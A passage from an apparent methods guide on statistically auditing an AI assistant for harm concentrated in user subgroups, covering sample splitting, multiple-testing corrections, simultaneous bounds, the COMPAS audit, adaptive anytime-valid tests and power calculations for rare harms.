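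The top fifths of two unrelated rankings would have 20% of their members in common. Rankings from two splits can overlap more than that even if all users run the same risk, because any two discovery samples of 4,000 share two thirds of their users, and so much of their noise. For the linear learner from the last section, we calculate that the scores from two splits would then have a correlation of about 2/3, and the top fifths would have about 54% of their members in common. An overlap of one half may therefore reflect only shared noise. To get a proper benchmark for any learner, the auditor can shuffle the harm labels and repeat the analysis. The auditor can also train two learners on separate thirds of the users and compare how they rank the remaining third. These learners have no training users in common, so their top fifths should overlap by much more than 20% only if both have found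 a real pattern.

Counting how often each attribute appears in the groups found also helps. In the three-pair example, second-language writing, phone use and night use would each appear in about two thirds of the splits, and the other 37 attributes would appear rarely. This is a good hint that the three matter together, though the auditor has not yet tested this.

### What the group profile can and can't support

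Chernozhukov and colleagues profile the highest and lowest scorers by averaging their attributes in each split, then report the median over splits for each characteristic separately. The resulting profile may describe a group that no split selected. In the three splits above, the share of second-language writers in the group was 100%, 100% and 50%, so the median is 100%. The medians for phone use and night use are also 100%, so the median profile describes second-language writers who use phones at night. These are the users at risk, but the auditor never tested them as a group, and the harm rate of about 8% reported with the profile belongs to groups twice as large.

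A difference in profile also doesn't test whether the attribute matters. The learner builds its score from the attributes, so high and low scorers will differ in their attributes whether or not they differ in harm. Suppose again that all users run the same risk and that the learner is linear. One of the 40 attributes will get the largest weight by chance. Typically, about 77% of the top fifth will have that attribute, against 23% of the bottom fifth. With 400 test users in each group, this difference is about 15 standard errors, so its p-value is practically zero. The difference is real, but it reflects only how the learner built its score. Chernozhukov and colleagues look at profiles only after the slope or the group averages have shown that effects vary. This is the right order, but even then the profile doesn't show which attribute is responsible.

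Correlated attributes make this harder. Suppose, unlike in the running example, that harm depends only on whether a user writes in a second language, with a rate of 6% for those who do and 4% for those who don't. The auditor also knows who has switched the app's menus out of English. 90% of second-language writers have done so, compared with 10% of other users. A learner could easily pick the menu setting instead, because it separates users almost as well, with harm rates of 5.8% and 4.2%. The profile would then show a larger difference in menu setting (100% against 0%) than in second-language writing (90% against 10%). A developer who redesigned the menus in response would not reduce the harm.

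An attribute can also matter without showing up in the profile. If harm falls on second-language writers with computers and on first-language writers with phones, half of the high scorers and half of the low scorers write in a second language, and half of each group use phones.

The earlier version of Chernozhukov and colleagues' paper analyzes a microcredit experiment in Morocco that covered 5,551 households in 162 villages. The researchers had matched the villages in 81 pairs, and a lender began to operate in one village of each pair. The learners' inputs were some characteristics of each household and the pair its village belonged to. To find out what distinguished the most affected fifth of households from the least affected fifth, the authors tried to predict which group a household was in from each kind of information separately. For the amount borrowed, with elastic net as the learner,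 the village pair explained 94% of the variation and the household characteristics explained 35%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so the two kinds of information must overlap.

Chernozhukov and colleagues conclude that village-level factors explain a significant part of the variation in effects, but note that the profile can't identify the causes of that variation. The first conclusion also needs caution, because the calculation accounts for who got high scores rather than who benefited. Each discovery sample had only about 34 households per village pair, so a learner could easily fit noise as an effect of place.

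Their finding about earlier businesses is more convincing because most other microcredit studies support it. When the outcome was the output of household businesses, 28% of households in the most affected fifth already had a non-agricultural business, compared with 5% in the least affected fifth. The other studies also report larger effects on output and profit for such households.

### Naming the group

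Naming a subgroup is a stronger claim than giving its profile, because the name covers everyone it fits, including users the learner gave low scores. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measured how often such names are correct. They used two *slice-discovery* algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, which group similar images on which a model makes many errors. The model detected objects such as trains and giraffes in photographs. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of images and described where the model seemed to fail. For comparison, some of the groups were random collections of errors.

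The researchers then looked for more images that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on all images of that type of object. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 70 of these (51%) were correct. The descriptions were correct 73% of the time for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. All three students who saw a group gave it the same name for only 25% of groups.

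Names that seemed to fit well were no more reliable. When a description matched at least 15 of the 20 images shown, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the algorithms look for errors. A group of 20 snowy photographs may contain the few snowy scenes the model gets wrong and leave out hundreds it gets right. An audit needs a test sample because of the same selection effect. The 20-point threshold was strict, so some of the names counted as incorrect may have described smaller real failures.

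Much of the work on slice discovery still aims for groups that look coherent. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) search directly for groups with high error and high similarity. On a benchmark with known failures, 47% to 61% of their method's ten top-ranked images belonged to the right group, compared with 36% to 53% for Domino. Coherence seems to help an algorithm find the members of a failing group, but Johnson and colleagues' results are a reason not to trust the name someone then gives the group.

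Language models can now do some of this work. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) separate forming a hypothesis from validating it, and use a language model for the validation. The user supplies a criterion, such as "Muslim" for a classifier that may wrongly flag comments about Muslims as toxic. The language model turns this into a yes-or-no question and answers it for every comment in the data. It can find relevant comments that a keyword search would miss, such as those that mention Saudi Arabia but not Islam.

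An auditor could use this to test groups that the 40 attributes don't cover, such as people asking about a relative's medicines. The auditor should give the language model only what the user wrote before the assistant answered. If the model also gets the answer, the harm may influence who counts as a member of the group.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to propose the names as well. One model lists likely causes of failure from a description of the task and captions of the images. Another scores how well each case matches each proposed cause, from 0 to 1. The method keeps a cause if errors become more frequent as the match gets closer. On a benchmark of failures defined by experts, 73% of the ten highest-ranked cases belonged to the right group, compared with 63% for the best earlier method.

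These names come from the task and the captions rather than from a set of errors, which avoids the problem that Johnson and colleagues identified. But the statistical check is weak. It fits a line to the errors within a sliding window of cases and keeps the name if the steepest slope in any window exceeds 0.2. A window can contain as few as five cases. If the match scores of five cases run from 0.90 to 0.94 in equal steps and only the closest match is an error, the slope is 20, a hundred times the threshold. The paper also uses a rank correlation with a significance test, which is safer, but testing many names still produces false positives. The method is a good source of hypotheses, but an auditor would need other data to test the names that pass.

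### Testing one fixed group

The simplest way to do that is to set some users aside at the start. The auditor might reserve 2,000 of the 6,000 and use the other 4,000 for everything else, including repeated splits, profiles and discussions of names. The auditor then writes down one rule, such as "second-language phone users at night", and tests it once on the reserved users. About 250 of them would fit this rule, and if the harm rates were 12% and 4%, the test would almost certainly detect the difference.

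Splitting the sample loses more power when the difference is small. If a pair of attributes had a harm rate of 6.5%, against 4.5% for everyone else, a one-sided test on 2,000 users would detect the difference about 55% of the time. A test on all 6,000 users, with the group named in advance, would detect it about 90% of the time. The reserved sample can also be used for only one test. If an auditor sees a disappointing result, adjusts the rule and tests again, the reserved sample has become part of the search.

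The auditor can freeze more than one rule. Jeong, Fox and Johari (2024), in *Identifying Sparse Treatment Effects in High-dimensional Outcome Spaces*, recommend this for trials that measure many outcomes, such as blood glucose at different times of day. They use a pilot study to select the few outcomes that the treatment seems to affect, then test only those on a second sample, so they correct only for the number of outcomes selected. Likewise, an auditor who freezes five rules needs to correct for five tests, not all 780 pairs.

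The auditor could also average the scores from all the splits and freeze the result. In the three-split example, a user's score is the share of splits whose group includes them. Users with all three attributes score 1, those with exactly two score 1/3, and everyone else scores 0. The average identifies the 750 users at risk, which no single split did. But with forests, nobody could state the resulting rule in a sentence. The auditor would still need reserved users to test it, because every other user's data has helped train some of the learners. Fava's theorem doesn't remove this need, because it concerns the average of the separate gaps, which is 4 points here, and not the gap for the averaged score, which is 8.

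If the auditor has already used all 6,000 users, the remaining option is to collect new data and pay reviewers to label more conversations. Naming the group first makes this cheaper, because the auditor can sample it more heavily. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 8% and 4%, the auditor needs about 870 conversations if half come from the named group, but about 1,340 if they come from users at random. The auditor can also use the new data to check whether the pattern has lasted. But if the developer has updated the model in the meantime, a negative result could mean that the original finding was wrong or that the update fixed the problem.

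### What use is a result without a name?

A finding about a learning procedure can be useful when a remedy only needs to reach the right people. The government of Haryana, for instance, wanted to know where to offer the most expensive combination of immunization incentives. A ranking of villages can answer that even if nobody knows why the programme works better in some of them. If the remedy has to address a cause, a developer could reasonably object that the finding is useless, because nobody can fix a model for "the users our procedure usually finds".

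An assistant's developer could use the harm score in the same way, by sending conversations with high-scored users through an extra check. In the example, the averaged score would select 750 users, or 12.5% of the total, who have 30% of the harmful conversations. The developer would have to fix the score first and measure its performance on reserved users, because a median p-value from 250 splits does not vouch for any one of the 250 scores. (A safeguard that picked one of the 250 rankings at random for each user would perform, on average, as well as the average ranking.)

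The safeguard should not inconvenience users much. Even among the 750 selected, 88% of conversations are harmless, so refusing or delaying answers would mostly burden people who were in no danger, all of whom write in a second language. A second automated review of the answer would be easier to justify.

The auditor can also use the score to choose which conversations to read next. About 12 of every 100 conversations from the selected users should be harmful, compared with 5 of every 100 chosen at random. Reviewers may notice, for example, that the assistant misreads abbreviations that second-language writers type on their phones. The developer could then work on fixing that problem, and the auditor would have a new hypothesis to test on other users.

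## How does the method compare with testing many named groups at once?

Repeated splitting can produce a significant result without giving the auditor a name for the users it describes. In the alternative method, the auditor first names every group that might be harmed, then tests all of them on all 6,000 users, requiring stronger evidence for each because there are so many groups.

### Correcting for 780 tests

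The simplest way to test many named groups at once is to use the *Bonferroni correction*. With m groups, the auditor calls a p-value significant only if it is at or below 0.05/m. The chance of at least one false positive, known as the *family-wise error rate*, is then at most m × 0.05/m = 5%, however much the groups overlap.

For the 780 pairs in the running example, the cut-off is 0.05/780, or 0.000064. To reach it, a pair needs a gap of about 3.8 standard errors, or 2.5 percentage points, whereas a pair named in advance needed only 1.1 points. The chance finding from the start of the audit, a gap of two points with a p-value of 0.001, now fails, since 780 × 0.001 = 0.78, far above 0.05.

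*Holm's procedure* is slightly less strict than the Bonferroni correction. The auditor sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/780, the next with 0.05/779 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. Holm's procedure gives the same family-wise guarantee and finds every group that Bonferroni does, but it rarely finds more when the list is this long and few groups are harmed.

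Splitting the data makes a pair with a higher harm rate harder to detect here than the 2.5-point cut-off does. Suppose one pair has a harm rate of 6.5% and everyone else 4.5%. Bonferroni would detect this pair about 25% of the time. An auditor who searched 4,000 users for the worst pair and tested it on the other 2,000 would, by a rough calculation, find and confirm the right pair only about 10% of the time, because the auditor would usually pick a different pair in the search. If the rates were 8% and 4%, Bonferroni would succeed 98% of the time and the split a little under 90%.

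Lengthening the list costs surprisingly little. There are 79,040 groups defined by three yes/no attributes, about a hundred times as many as the pairs, but the cut-off rises only from 3.8 to 4.8 standard errors. The larger cost is that each group now has only 750 users, so the gap must be about 4.1 points. Even so, the second-language writers who use phones at night, with a harm rate of 12% against 4%, would pass more than 99% of the time. (At such strict cut-offs, extreme counts are several times as likely as the normal approximation implies, so the auditor should use an exact test.)

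An auditor who expects many harmed groups may prefer to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flagged groups that are flagged wrongly. In the usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, the auditor finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 0.10/780, then flags the groups with the k smallest p-values. This keeps the rate at or below 10% if the tests are independent or related in certain ways.

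Suppose again that second-language phone users have a harm rate of 8% and everyone else 4%. The method would typically flag about 20 pairs, of which about two would be false. But about 17 of the rest would be pairs like "second-language writers with a paid account", whose harm rate is higher than other users' (6% against 4.7%) only because half of them use phones. Such flags count as correct in the false discovery rate, although paying has nothing to do with the harm. The auditor should treat the 20 flags as one cluster and look for what the flagged pairs have in common.

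### Bounds that hold for every group at once

Bonferroni ignores the overlap between groups, which makes it stricter than necessary. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the overlap, and they also estimate how large each difference is. They define a group's *disparity* as

ε(G) = E[L | G] − θ,

where L is any measure of performance and θ is a target. In the audit, L is the harm label and θ could be the overall harm rate of 5%. Second-language phone users, at 8%, then have a disparity of 3 points.

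To find out how far the estimates could be off, Cherian and Candès use the *bootstrap*, which treats the sample as if it were the population:

1. Draw 6,000 users from the 6,000 with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. For every group, calculate how far its disparity in the new sample exceeds its disparity in the original one, and divide by a scale that depends on the group's size.
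3. Record the largest of these scaled deviations.
4. Repeat this 500 times and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values.
5. For each group, multiply that percentile by the group's scale and subtract the result from the estimated disparity. This gives a lower bound.

Because the percentile comes from the largest deviation on the list, all the lower bounds are correct at the same time about 95% of the time. Upper bounds work the same way in the other direction.

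The choice of scale matters because small groups are noisy. In a group of ten users, one more harmful conversation raises the harm rate by ten percentage points. Without a scale, such groups would produce nearly all the largest deviations, and a group of 3,000 would get the same wide margin as a group of ten. The bootstrap also becomes unreliable, because the estimates for tiny groups don't stabilize as the sample grows.

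Cherian and Candès first stabilize the deviations by multiplying them by the square of the group's share of the users. But this makes the margins for small groups far too wide. Compared with an ordinary standard error, the margin for a group with 1% of users is inflated 125 times as much as the margin for a group with 25%. They therefore rescale again, so that the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, as in an ordinary confidence interval, down to a floor that was 1% of the data in their experiments. Below the floor, halving a group's size quadruples its margin. The second rescaling gives usable bounds on most groups but somewhat looser ones on the very largest.

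The chance that all the bounds hold approaches 95% as the sample grows, but it can fall short in small samples. In simulations, bounds that should have held together 90% of the time did so 81% to 87% of the time with 100 to 400 observations, and 88% to 91% of the time with 1,600. The gain over Bonferroni depends on how much the listed groups overlap. It would be small for the 780 pairs, because each pair shares an attribute with only a tenth of the others, and larger for groups such as overlapping age ranges.

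### Certifying and flagging

The auditor can use these methods to *certify* a group as adequately served, by showing that its disparity is below some tolerance, or to *flag* it as harmed, by showing that its disparity is above some tolerance. Many groups will be neither certified nor flagged.

Cherian and Candès consider a false certificate worse than a false flag. They therefore limit the chance of issuing even one false certificate, but allow a small share of the flags to be wrong. That seems right when a flag only leads to a closer look. An auditor whose flags will be published, or will force a developer to withdraw a product, has reason to apply the stricter standard to flags as well.

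Certificates require a lot of data. For a pair of attributes with exactly average risk, the margin of error is about 1.9 points after correction for 780 pairs. Only about 60% of such pairs would receive a certificate with a tolerance of two points above average, while 99% would with a tolerance of three points.

Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, certify models on much weaker evidence. They replace the bootstrap with a method that reweights the observed cases until every disparity is zero and measures how uneven the weights must be. They report that it is faster by several orders of magnitude and that its intervals contain the true value at closer to the nominal rate. But they certify a model as fair whenever the interval includes zero. A single group of 100 users with a harm rate of 10%, twice the target, would pass about 45% of the time,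 and a smaller group with the same rate would pass more often. An auditor could keep the faster intervals and issue a certificate only when the whole interval lies below the tolerance.

### What the COMPAS audit flagged

Cherian and Candès tested flagging on COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants. The news organization ProPublica had collected data on 6,781 people, including whether they reoffended within two years. A *false positive* is a person rated high-risk who did not reoffend. Cherian and Candès formed groups from race, sex and age (58 by one count in their paper, 48 by another). They flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above average, with a false discovery rate of 10%.

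The audit flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. Among African-American defendants, it flagged the younger ones. ProPublica had reported that false positives were more common among African-American than Caucasian defendants, and the audit suggests that youth matters as well. It doesn't show that race is irrelevant for older defendants, because their disparity may be real but smaller than five points.

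Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, had argued for a different measure, the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. Cherian and Candès certified with 90% confidence that this share was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for African-American than for Caucasian defendants. They flagged women, women under 25 and Caucasian women under 25 for a share at least five points below average. Since each group contains the next, the three flags may reflect one problem. The audit flagged different groups under this measure, and correcting for multiple tests cannot determine which measure is right.

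The 10% limit also applies only to the list of flags as a whole. If a newspaper picks the most striking flag, the chance that it is false may be much higher. Cherian and Candès prove that the limit holds in large samples for yes/no outcomes with a known target, and they expect it to hold when the auditor must estimate the target. They found encouraging evidence in the published version of *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, where they audited income predictions for 89 groups from census data, repeating each test 1,000 times. On average, at most 4.5% of flags were false.

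### When the list is too long to search

The idea of auditing huge collections of groups is older than these tests. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a classifier that approves only black men and white women. It approves half of each gender and half of each race, so it looks fair when race and gender are checked separately. An auditor has to check combinations of the two to notice that it rejects every black woman and every white man.

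Kearns and colleagues found that the main obstacle to testing many groups is computation, not the amount of data. With d yes/no attributes, a sample proportional to d is enough to estimate the rates of 2^d groups to a given accuracy, though they weight each disparity by the group's size, so small groups count for little. They proved that finding an unfairly treated group is equivalent to *weak agnostic learning*, which here means finding a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions somewhat better than guessing. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can always do this in a reasonable time, even for groups defined by simple combinations of attributes.

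This result concerns the worst case, and Kearns and colleagues stress that ordinary learning methods often succeed in practice. It hardly affects the running example, where a group with at least 5% of users can combine at most four of the 40 attributes. That leaves about 1.5 million groups, and a computer can check them all. Checking every group becomes difficult when groups can depend on any weighted combination of many attributes, or on the text of a conversation.

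*Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) shows that if the attributes follow a normal distribution, an auditor can efficiently search all the groups formed by cutting the population in half with a straight boundary through its centre. If the boundary can lie anywhere, the problem remains hard under cryptographic assumptions, even when the auditor only has to say whether a harmed group exists. So for rich collections of groups, a learner's failure to find a harmed group does not show that none exists.

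*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes Slice Finder, a practical search tool from the same period. The tool starts with groups defined by one attribute, adds attributes one at a time, and compares each group with the rest of the data. Nobody knows beforehand how many groups such a search will test, so Slice Finder controls false discoveries by *alpha-investing*. The search begins with a budget of, say, 0.05. Each test uses some of the budget, and each significant result adds some back. Slice Finder risks the whole budget on each test, on the assumption that the largest groups and differences, which it tests first, are real.

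However, Slice Finder tests only groups whose observed difference already exceeds a threshold, and its error budget doesn't account for the groups this filter removes. In the running example, suppose nobody is worse off than anyone else and the filter requires a gap of 1.5 points. About eight of the 780 pairs would pass the filter by chance, each with a p-value of about 0.01 or less, and the first one tested would count as a discovery. Slice Finder's default view of the data is useful for exploration, but its findings still need a valid test.

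### What should a group be compared with?

Slice Finder compares each group with everyone else, and Cherian and Candès usually compare it with the average. Sutariya and Petersen's meval, a toolbox for medical-imaging models, compares each group with one *complementary* group, which differs from it on every defining attribute. They wanted to avoid comparing every group with every other, which would take 303,810 tests for 780 pairs. For women under 25, the complement is men aged 25 or over, so the test leaves out older women and younger men. The toolbox shuffles cases between the two groups to get a p-value and applies Holm's procedure. The user sets a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes to combine.

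This makes exploration manageable, but it can miss even extreme differences in treatment. In the example of Kearns and colleagues, the complement of black men is white women, and the classifier approves everyone in both groups. The complement of black women is white men, and it rejects everyone in both. All four comparisons of combined groups would therefore show no difference. Comparing each group with everyone else would reveal the pattern.

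*Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer et al., 2026) presents a method that searches for the subgroup of a protected class with the most significant bias compared with the equivalent subgroup outside that class. For example, it could compare black men with white men. The method suits an auditor who has one attribute in mind, such as second-language writing, and wants to know in which subgroup it matters most.

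### Choosing where to look during the audit

All the methods so far start with a finished set of labels. But reviewers' time is often scarce, so auditors read a few conversations, follow up whatever looks bad and stop when they are convinced. This makes ordinary p-values invalid. An auditor who checks the p-value after every new label will eventually see it fall below 0.05, even if the null hypothesis is true.

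*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) offers a test that allows all of this. The null hypothesis is that every subgroup above a minimum size, such as 5% of users, meets a performance threshold. At each step, the auditor picks a group, draws a random case from it and gets a label. The choice of group can depend on everything seen so far.

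The evidence accumulates like a gambler's winnings, starting from 1. Suppose the threshold is a harm rate of at most 6%, and the auditor bets that the chosen group's rate is 12%. A harmful conversation multiplies the winnings by 12/6 = 2, and a harmless one by 88/94, or about 0.94. If the group's true rate is 6%, the expected multiplier is

0.06 × 2 + 0.94 × (88/94) = 0.12 + 0.88 = 1,

and if the true rate is lower, so is the multiplier. Under the null hypothesis, no way of choosing groups can produce an expected profit. A relative of Markov's inequality, due to Ville, then limits the chance that the winnings ever reach 20 to 1 in 20. The auditor can reject the null hypothesis as soon as they do.

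The auditor uses every label both to guide the search and as evidence, as in the sequential test over folds, but here the auditor can change direction after a single conversation. If the auditor sampled only second-language writers using phones at night from the start, whose harm rate is 12%, the winnings would reach 20 after about 120 conversations on average. For second-language phone users as a whole, whose harm rate is 8%, it would take about 930 conversations, even with the best possible bet.

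Zhou and colleagues got faster results because their simulated failures were more severe. They used 448 graduate-level science questions, set the required accuracy at 85%, and lowered the accuracy on chemistry, in the worst case to 25–40%. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could reject the null hypothesis after 15 to 25 questions. Auditors who had to find it as they went needed more questions, but did much better than those with a fixed sampling plan. The best version adjusted the size of its bets to past results and held back part of its stake, so that an unproductive start didn't use it all up. No version reported a failure when there was none. In a second experiment, on a language model that extracts information from clinical notes, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the categories with the lowest accuracy.

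A rejection shows that some group fails, but it may not identify which one, since the auditor may have built up winnings across several groups. The auditor also has to draw cases at random from real users in each group. If the auditor writes the test cases instead, Zhou and colleagues advise describing the result as a finding about those cases, because the failing group may be rarer among real users than the minimum size.

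Zhou and colleagues also define what it means to pass. The auditor sets a budget of cases for finding a failing group. After that, a second set of bets tests the claim that the auditor's strategy has found one and is now sampling from it. If that claim is rejected, the model has passed this audit. A pass implies that no sizeable group fails only if the strategy would eventually find any such group, and even then only as the budget grows without limit. In the experiments, models with real weaknesses often passed when the sampling plan was fixed. Zhou and colleagues note that such a result is mathematically correct but easy to mistake for proof of robustness.

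### Which approach suits which audit?

| | Median p-value over splits | Corrected tests and simultaneous bounds | Flagging with a false discovery rate | Adaptive betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a positive result supports | The learner usually finds users with more harm | This named group has more harm | Most of these named groups have more harm | At least one sizeable group exceeds the threshold |
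| Groups covered | Any that the learner can find | Those on the list | Those on the list | Any sizeable group the auditor can sample |
| Use of labels | Each split tests on part of the data | Every label counts for every group | Every label counts for every group | Each label guides the search and adds evidence |
| Clean bill of health | No | Yes, for listed groups and within a tolerance | No | Only with a strong enough search strategy |

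If the harmed users probably share two or three recorded attributes, the auditor should test every such combination and correct for the number of tests. In the running example, this detects more than sample splitting does and also identifies the group. It is also the only approach here that lets a developer say, with a stated error rate, that particular groups are not much worse off than average.

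Testing a list of named groups is less useful when many attributes each add a little harm. Suppose ten of 40 attributes each add one point to a user's harm rate. Testing all 40 separately, with a Bonferroni correction, would detect at least one of the ten about 68% of the time. A linear learner trained on 4,000 users and tested on 2,000 would give a significant result about 60% of the time. A permutation test of the same kind of score on all 6,000 users would give one about 87% of the time, because it adds up the small effects and doesn't split the data.

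Splitting is most useful when nobody can list the groups in advance, for example when the learner works from the text of conversations. Cherian and Candès themselves recommend a split for infinite collections of groups. The auditor grows a tree on one part of the data, treats its final groups as a short list, and uses the other part to decide which of them to flag. Adaptive betting is the better choice when the labels don't exist yet and each one is expensive, if the failures are large enough to detect in a few hundred cases.

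An auditor with enough data can also use both approaches by dividing the 5% error rate between them in advance. Testing the 780 pairs at 2.5% instead of 5% raises the required gap only from 2.5 to 2.6 points. The auditor can use the other 2.5% for a test based on a learner, in case the harmed users are not on the list.

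## How many users does such an audit need, and what must be fixed in advance?

A sample of 6,000 users may be too small, whichever test the auditor prefers. The auditor can check this before anyone reads a conversation, because the calculation needs only a guess at the overall harm rate and a decision about which gaps are worth finding.

### What 2,000 test users can show

A test's *power* is the chance that it gives a significant result when a gap of a given size exists. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest gap for which the power reaches a chosen level, usually 80%. Suppose the auditor tests on 2,000 users and compares the 400 with the highest harm scores to the other 1,600. With an overall harm rate p of 5%, the standard error of the gap is

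√(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)) = √(0.0475 × (1/400 + 1/1,600)) ≈ 0.0122,

or 1.22 percentage points. A one-sided 5% test is significant if the observed gap exceeds 1.645 standard errors, or 2.0 points. If the true gap were exactly 2.0 points, the observed gap would exceed that cut-off only half the time. To exceed it 80% of the time, the true gap must be another 0.842 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.842 standard deviations below its mean. The minimum detectable effect is therefore

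(1.645 + 0.842) × 1.22 ≈ 3.0 points,

which means harm rates of about 7.4% in the top fifth and 4.4% elsewhere. If the auditor could test on all 6,000 users, the groups would have 1,200 and 4,800 members, the standard error would be 0.70 points, and the minimum detectable effect would be just under 1.8 points. (The formula flatters the test a little, because a group with a higher harm rate also has a noisier one. Allowing for this raises 3.0 to about 3.2.)

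These figures refer to the gap the ranking achieves. In an earlier example, the harmed users had a rate 4 points above everyone else's, but an imperfect ranking gave the top fifth a rate of 7.0% and the rest a rate of 4.5%. A test on 2,000 users would detect that 2.5-point gap only about 65% of the time.

The auditor can also use the formula to find how many users are needed to detect a given gap. Detecting a gap of 2 points takes about 4,600 test users, or 13,800 users in total if a third are used for testing. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many. For the causal question, the signal has about four times the variance, so an audit with 2,000 test users could detect a difference between the new version's effects on the two groups only if it were about 6 points or more.

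These calculations are for a single split, so they are only a guide to the median p-value. In the simple model used earlier, where the statistics from any two splits have a correlation of 0.5, an effect that one split detects 80% of the time gives a significant median 88% of the time and a significant doubled median 77% of the time. But the model assumes that every split finds the same pattern, and larger test samples don't help the median if most splits miss the harmed users. Chernozhukov and colleagues report that in a simple simulated example, not knowing the form of the variation reduced power about as much as halving the sample. They advise researchers whose main goal is to find such variation to plan for more participants than a test of the average effect would need.

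### A harm that strikes one user in a thousand

Serious harms are often much rarer than 5%. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and found that 0.076% had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This figure includes users with such signs whether or not the model harmed them, so a harm confined to these users would be at least as rare.

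With a harm rate of 0.1%, the 2,000 test users would have an expected two harmful conversations, 0.4 of them in the top fifth. The formula still gives 0.44 points, but the normal approximation behind it is no longer accurate. If there are two harmful conversations and both come from top-scored users, the gap is 0.5 points, or 2.8 standard errors, which would give a p-value of 0.002. The actual probability of both landing in the top fifth by chance is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. An *exact test*, which counts the possible arrangements instead of assuming a normal distribution, gives the correct p-value of 0.04.

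The exact test is valid even with so few harmful conversations, but it would often miss a real difference. About 41% of such test samples would contain at most one harmful conversation, too few for any result to be significant. Even if every harmful conversation came from the top fifth, the test would detect this only 59% of the time. The search for subgroups would be even less reliable, because a discovery sample of 4,000 users would have about four harmful conversations, and by chance alone those four users would all give the same answer on about five of the 40 attributes.

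An audit's ability to detect a difference depends on the number of harmful conversations. At a harm rate of 5%, the test on 2,000 users had about 100 of them. At a rate of 0.1%, the auditor needs about 105,000 test users to get about 100 harmful conversations again and detect the same relative difference. The whole audit then needs roughly 315,000 users.

Reviewers can't feasibly read 315,000 conversations by hand, so auditors screen them first. Sharma and colleagues had a small language model discard clearly irrelevant conversations and a larger one rate the rest. The small model's step kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of the problems under study. Suppose an auditor's screen catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would flag about 3,400 of the 315,000, few enough for reviewers to read them all, and about 280 of the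 flagged conversations would be harmful.

Reviewers can't skip this step. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If an auditor relied on labels that wrongly marked 0.1% of harmless conversations as harmful, half the recorded harms would be false, and the audit would need about twice as many users. A screen that misses more cases in some groups than in others is a more serious problem, and adding users can't correct it.

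*Case-control sampling* saves work after the auditor has found the harmful conversations. The auditor keeps all of them (the cases) and draws a random sample of the harmless ones (the controls). This helps when an attribute takes a lot of work to collect, for instance because someone must read each conversation to record what the user asked for. With 100 cases and 400 controls, the auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 31% of the cases and 20% of the controls had high harm scores. With unlimited controls, the auditor would have the same chance if 30% of the cases had high scores, so including the other 100,000 harmless conversations would add almost nothing.

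The sample no longer shows how common harm is, because the auditor chose it so that a fifth of its conversations are harmful. The auditor can recover the harm rates by weighting the controls up to their true number. The *odds ratio*, which compares the odds of harm in two groups, needs no weights. For a rare harm, it nearly equals the ratio of the two harm rates.

### How much data for the search and how much for the test?

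More discovery data give a better score that varies less between splits, while more test data make the test more likely to detect a real pattern. The best division depends on the kind of pattern the auditor expects, as two examples illustrate. In the first, ten of the 40 attributes each add one percentage point to the harm rate, and a linear learner combines them into a score. In the second, users with one particular pair of attributes have a harm rate of 8%, against 4% for everyone else, and the learner reports the worst pair it finds. The table gives rough estimates of the chance of finding and confirming each pattern with 6,000 users and a single split.

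| Discovery users | Test users | Ten small effects | One harmed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 55% | 15% |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 65% | 50% |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 65% | 80% |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 60% | just under 90% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 40% | 75% |

When many attributes each matter a little, even a rough score picks up some of the pattern, so power is limited mainly by the data left for the test. When only one pair of attributes matters, the search needs enough data to find it among 780 pairs, because even a powerful test is useless on the wrong pair. An even split does reasonably well in both cases. *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* (2025) reports a result similar to the second case in economic forecasting. Its split-sample test gained power when the share of data used to find the groups rose from 10% to 30%, because the estimated groups were closer to the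 true ones.

In *Optimal Sample Splitting for Observational Studies*, Yin and Small (2026) use simulation to choose the splitting fraction. They study which of many health outcomes an exposure affects, using one part of the data to pick outcomes and the other to test them. They add artificial effects to some of the outcomes in real data from unexposed people, then measure the power at every fraction from 1% to 99%. Power is typically flat near its peak, so they accept any fraction whose power is within 5% of the highest.

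An auditor can do the same by keeping the real users' attributes and inventing harm labels that follow a plausible pattern. Since this uses none of the real labels, it can't bias the later test. It also gives a much better estimate of power than the formula, because each run can include the learner, the 250 splits and the median.

An auditor who also wants a median confidence interval has more reason to use a larger discovery sample, because the interval relies on rankings that are consistent across splits.

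### Small groups

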